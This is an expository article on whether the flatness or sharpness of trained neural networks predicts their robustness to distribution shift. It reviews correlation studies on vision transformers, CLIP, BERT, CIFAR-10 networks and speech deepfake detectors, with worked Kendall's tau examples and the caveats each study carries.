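Measured flatness sometimes predicts which model copes better with shift, but not reliably enough to choose a model by flatness alone. Among small networks trained from scratch, the sharper ones tend to lose more accuracy on corrupted images, but among pretrained networks fine-tuned for a new task, the sharper ones often cope better with shift.

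To test whether flatness predicts robustness to shift, researchers train many models, measure the sharpness of each, and check whether the flatter ones do better on shifted data. Experiments with SAM or weight averaging instead change the training and check whether accuracy rises. The two tests can disagree. SAM could improve every model by two points even if sharpness didn't predict which models were more accurate. Sharpness could also predict accuracy only because both depend on the learning rate, in which case reducing sharpness another way might not help.

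### Comparing two rankings

Suppose someone trains five models and records the sharpness of each on the training data and its error on shifted data.

| Model | Sharpness | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% |
| B | 2 | 24% |
| C | 3 | 22% |
| D | 4 | 30% |
| E | 5 | 28% |

Five models form ten pairs. In eight of them, the sharper model has the higher error. The exceptions are B with C and D with E. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs:

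$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

The rank correlation is 1 if sharpness and error rank the models in the same order, about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A value of 0.4 means that sharpness orders 70% of the pairs of models correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Sharper models that did better

Until 2023, most of the evidence that flatter networks do better came from small convolutional networks and small images. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested the idea on large pretrained models and vision transformers. They used adaptive sharpness, which limits the change in each weight to a fraction $\rho$ of that weight's own size:

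$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \rho|w_i|} L_S(w+\delta) - L_S(w)$$

They averaged this over subsets $S$ of 256 training examples. With $\rho = 0.002$, no weight can move by more than 0.2%. In the two-weight network, the largest such change raises $uv$ from 1 to 1.004 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, so rescaling has no effect. A second version divides each example's logits by their standard deviation across classes, so that a network doesn't look flat merely because its predictions are confident. An average-case version uses random changes instead of the worst one.

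One collection held 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings. Another held 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions; 71 of them had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives $\tau$ between sharpness and error, so a negative value means sharper models tended to have lower error. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and in unusual places.

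| Models | Sharpness measure | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | Worst case | −0.42 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| Trained on ImageNet | Worst case, normalised logits | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Trained on ImageNet | Average case, normalised logits | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned from CLIP | Worst case | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
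| Fine-tuned from CLIP | Worst case, normalised logits | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

For fine-tuned CLIP models, worst-case sharpness was a poor predictor of ordinary test error, but the sharper models clearly did better under shift. The learning rate probably explains why. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate changes CLIP's features less, and those features cope well with shift because they were learned from a much larger dataset. Small learning rates also tend to leave a network at a sharper point.

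Normalising the logits removed the negative correlation for the transformers trained on ImageNet, so much of it probably came from differences in certainty. With the average-case measure, the flatter model even did better in about 70% of pairs. For similar transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, however, the same measure at the same radius gave correlations between −0.08 and −0.14.

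Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied 50 copies of BERT, a language model, that others had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy was nearly identical on ordinary test data, but ranged from 5% to 55% on one kind of sentence pair designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts. Worst-case sharpness was almost unrelated to these differences in accuracy, with most correlations slightly negative.

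There may be no single sharpness measure that suits all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this for a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. With a suitable rescaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. For coefficients $(2, 0, 0)$ both measures are 2, while for $(1, 1, 1)$ average-case sharpness is 3 and worst-case sharpness is 1. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, which helps if only a few inputs matter, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure, which suits data where many inputs matter equally.

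### Forty measures and 10,000 training configurations

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, compared sharpness with other generalisation measures on a much larger scale. They trained three kinds of small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, and tested them on clean images and two sets of altered ones. They also fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS and VLCS, leaving out one domain at a time. In total, they covered over 10,000 configurations and more than 40 measures, all computed without test data.

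They correlated each measure with the gap between training and test accuracy. In the table, "positive" means that models with a higher value of the measure had a larger gap.

| Family of measures | Clean CIFAR-10 | Altered CIFAR-10 | Unseen domains, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and output statistics | Mixed | Sign often flips | Close to zero |
| Weight norms and margins | Mostly negative | Mostly negative | Mixed |
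| Sharpness | Mostly positive | Positive, often stronger | Negative for Hessian measures |
| Gradient size and noise | Mixed, weak | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
| Information criteria (fit plus a penalty for complexity) | Mixed, weak | Mostly positive | Negative or zero |
| Calibration error | Mixed, weak | Mostly positive | Weak |

Sharpness measures were the most consistent family on CIFAR-10. They became more informative under corruption, which is the best support for the flatness hypothesis in this kind of test. Calibration error and gradient noise also became useful under corruption, though they were not very informative on clean images.

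On the fine-tuned models, the correlation $\tau$ between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the gap on unseen domains was −0.32 for both PACS and VLCS. This part of the study is much smaller than the headline number, with 12 settings and one random seed for each left-out domain. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, $\tau$ over 12 models would typically differ from zero by about 0.22, and an average over four domains by about 0.11, so the reversal for $\lambda_{\max}$ is probably real. A measure that takes the steepest rise in loss over several step lengths gave +0.09 and +0.12, which could easily be chance. The zeros for model size are uninformative because every fine-tuned model had the same architecture.

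Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already lies in a broad flat region, and that adapting to a new task may require a sharper point within it. The learning rate is a simpler explanation, as it was for CLIP. On VLCS, the distance the weights had moved from their pretrained values predicted the gap as strongly as $\lambda_{\max}$ did ($\tau$ = +0.32), so models that stayed closer to their starting point tended to lose less accuracy.

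The result also depends on whether sharpness is compared with the accuracy gap or with accuracy on new data. A model with 99% training accuracy and 75% accuracy on new data has a gap of 24 points, and one with 80% and 60% has a gap of 20, although the first is clearly the better model. A network that has fitted its training data less closely often has a smaller gap, and its uncertainty also makes its loss more curved. That could produce a negative correlation between sharpness and the gap even if sharpness had no link to resistance to shift. On PACS, the correlation for $\lambda_{\max}$ was more strongly negative in the training domains (−0.55) than in the unseen ones.

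### Changing one setting at a time

A measure might rank models well overall only because it reflects one setting, such as the optimiser. To check for this, Nakai and colleagues compared pairs of models that differ in a single hyperparameter and counted how often each measure ranked a pair wrongly. An error rate of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

When only the learning rate changed, most measures had high error rates on both clean and corrupted images, though some sharpness and gradient measures did better than the rest under corruption. When only weight decay changed, sharpness and weight norms did comparatively well on clean images. Under corruption, the information criteria, calibration error and gradient measures did best, although several sharpness measures were still among the better ones.

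The correlations were less stable for the fine-tuned models. On PACS, the correlation between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the gap on unseen domains was −0.36 when the learning rate varied and −0.08 when weight decay varied. On VLCS, the correlation for a flatness measure based on squared gradients changed sign, from −0.50 when the learning rate varied to +0.33 when weight decay varied.

Nakai and colleagues also estimated how much each measure helps predict which of two models has the larger gap once the training settings are known. Their score is the share of the remaining uncertainty that disappears when one learns which model scores higher on the measure. They took the lowest share over different ways of holding settings fixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the measure using several step lengths scored highest, at 0.046, so even the best predictor adds little in its least favourable case. The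 same measure scored 0.001 on clean images.

### Detecting fake speech

*From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) looks much more favourable to flatness. Huang, Liu and colleagues trained detectors on clean English recordings with six kinds of faked speech, then tested them on other languages, transmission channels and faking methods. Across 24 systems, sharper detectors had higher error rates, and the correlation was statistically significant on five of six out-of-domain test sets. Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and error rate was 0.72 for recordings collected in the wild and 0.63 for speech sent through different channels, but 0.32 to 0.36 on the other four.

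However, they measured sharpness on the labelled test sets, not on the training data. A team with labelled recordings from the new setting can measure the error directly. Sharpness and error on the same test set are also linked by construction, because the loss is steep wherever a model is wrong. In a one-weight model with an input of 1, moving the weight by 0.05 against the label raises the loss by 0.048 for an example misclassified with a margin of −3 and by 0.002 for one classified correctly with a margin of 3. So a detector that makes more mistakes on a test set will usually look sharper there.

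The systems also ranged from a detector trained from scratch to large pretrained speech models. On the recordings from the wild, the detector trained from scratch had an error rate of 34% with ordinary training, and the best pretrained model had 6%. Pretraining could explain much of the correlation, since the pretrained model that Huang and colleagues examined in detail was also less sharp than the scratch-trained detector.

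### Augmentation, flatness and corrupted images

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, suggest why flatter models might also be more robust. Their argument resembles the one behind relative flatness, but converts changes in the weights into changes in the input rather than in the features. If a model that computes $\theta x$ with $\theta = 2$ is right on all inputs between 0.95 and 1.05, it stays right at $x = 1$ for all weights between 1.9 and 2.1.

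Using a linear approximation, they show that for any change of length $\gamma$ to a network's weights, some input change of length at most $\gamma\,\sigma_\theta/\sigma_x$ has the same effect on its output. $\sigma_\theta$ is the largest singular value of the output's derivatives in the weights, and $\sigma_x$ is the smallest singular value of its derivatives in the input. If an augmentation produced every image within some distance of the original, a perfectly trained network would therefore have to be flat. Their theorem compares the sharpest perfect solutions with and without augmentation, but it allows the two to be equally sharp, so it doesn't guarantee that training with augmentation finds a flatter solution. Their bound on the loss under shift also keeps the distance term that made the earlier bounds uninformative.

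They tested five augmentations on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on PACS. The sharpness column gives a measure that averages the loss over random weight changes.

| Augmentation | Augmented images within distance 0.5 of the original | Sharpness | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on unseen PACS domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.43 | 30.5% | 79.8% |
| AugMix | 9.6% | 0.54 | 15.2% | 82.1% |
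| RandAugment | 3.9% | 0.45 | 19.7% | 83.4% |
| PixMix | 0.15% | 0.37 | 10.6% | 79.5% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 0.72 | 31.9% | 64.4% |
| StyleAugment | 0% | 1.13 | 30.5% | 83.7% |

The three augmentations that produce some nearby images gave flatter networks and roughly a third to two thirds fewer errors on corrupted images. Across the six rows, $\tau$ between this sharpness measure and the corruption error is 0.6. For a PAC-Bayes measure from the same experiment, $\tau$ is only 0.2, because that measure ranks the DeepAugment network flattest although it made the most errors.

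The number of nearby images doesn't explain the ranking within the successful group, since PixMix produces very few and did best. Its share of nearby images is almost the same at distances of 0.01 and 0.5, so PixMix probably left these images nearly unchanged, which would not give the dense coverage that the theorem needs.

The pattern does not hold on PACS. StyleAugment, which produces no nearby images, had the highest accuracy on that dataset, presumably because PACS domains differ in style and StyleAugment randomises it. On OfficeHome, another collection with several visual domains, it was 3.7 points worse than no augmentation. How well an augmentation matches the shift seems to matter more than how flat it makes the network. In the later conference version, Yoo and Yoon describe the link between nearby images and flatness on the ImageNet datasets as clear but "not perfectly monotone".

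### How a correlation reverses across recipes

Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and errors under shift of 30%, 32% and 34%. Three others, trained with strong augmentation, have sharpness 11, 12 and 13 and errors of 20%, 22% and 24%. Kendall's $\tau$ between sharpness and error is 1 within each recipe. Across all six networks, the flatter network has the lower error in all six pairs within a recipe but in none of the nine pairs between recipes, so $\tau = (6-9)/15 = -0.2$. The flattest network has an error of 30%, 10 percentage points higher than the best network's.

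Andriushchenko and colleagues found this pattern in 200 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Sharpness correlated strongly with ordinary test error among networks that shared augmentation and Mixup settings. Over all the networks, $\tau$ was 0.30 with normalised logits and −0.36 without. On corrupted images, the values were 0.18 and −0.42, and even the pattern within recipes was less clear because the groups overlapped so much. Vision transformers had no strong positive correlation even within a recipe. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that their augmented networks were sharper and more accurate on corrupted images. They describe their mixed trends as consistent with Simpson's paradox, the statistical name for such reversals.

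Architecture can cause the same problem. When Cheng and colleagues combined large-perturbation sharpness with the weight norm, 3% to 6% of comparisons were wrong within each of four network designs, but 29.9% were wrong when they pooled networks of different architectures. Replacing the weight norm with the size of the logits reduced the pooled error rate to 2.1%. Better measures can repair some reversals, although these results concern ordinary test data.

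Holding the training loss fixed may help too, because it removes most differences in the models' certainty. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) introduces a measure that correlated better with the ordinary generalisation gap than several existing measures did across 1,152 networks, all trained to a loss of 0.01. No one has shown that this advantage holds under distribution shift.

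### Choosing a model without data from the new setting

Sharpness is a poor basis for choosing between training recipes, such as strong versus weak augmentation or pretraining versus training from scratch. These choices change sharpness for reasons unrelated to robustness, and they often matter more than anything that varies within a recipe.

Within one recipe, the evidence that flatness predicts how well a model copes with shift is better for networks trained from scratch than for fine-tuned ones. Choosing fine-tuned models by flatness would tend to favor those trained with high learning rates, which coped worse with shift in the CLIP experiments. Flatter fine-tuned models don't always do worse, though. Taleghani and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning a convolutional network, including different learning rates and frozen layers, and found that flatter networks were more accurate on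 the new task, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between accuracy and sharpness. That result doesn't cover resistance to a further shift.

A team whose training data come from several sources, such as hospitals, can check whether flatter models do better or worse under its own recipe by training the candidates without one hospital's data and testing them on that hospital. This experiment also measures each candidate's accuracy on an unfamiliar hospital, so sharpness is worth using only if it improves on ranking the candidates by that accuracy. Neither Andriushchenko and colleagues nor Nakai and colleagues tested whether it does.
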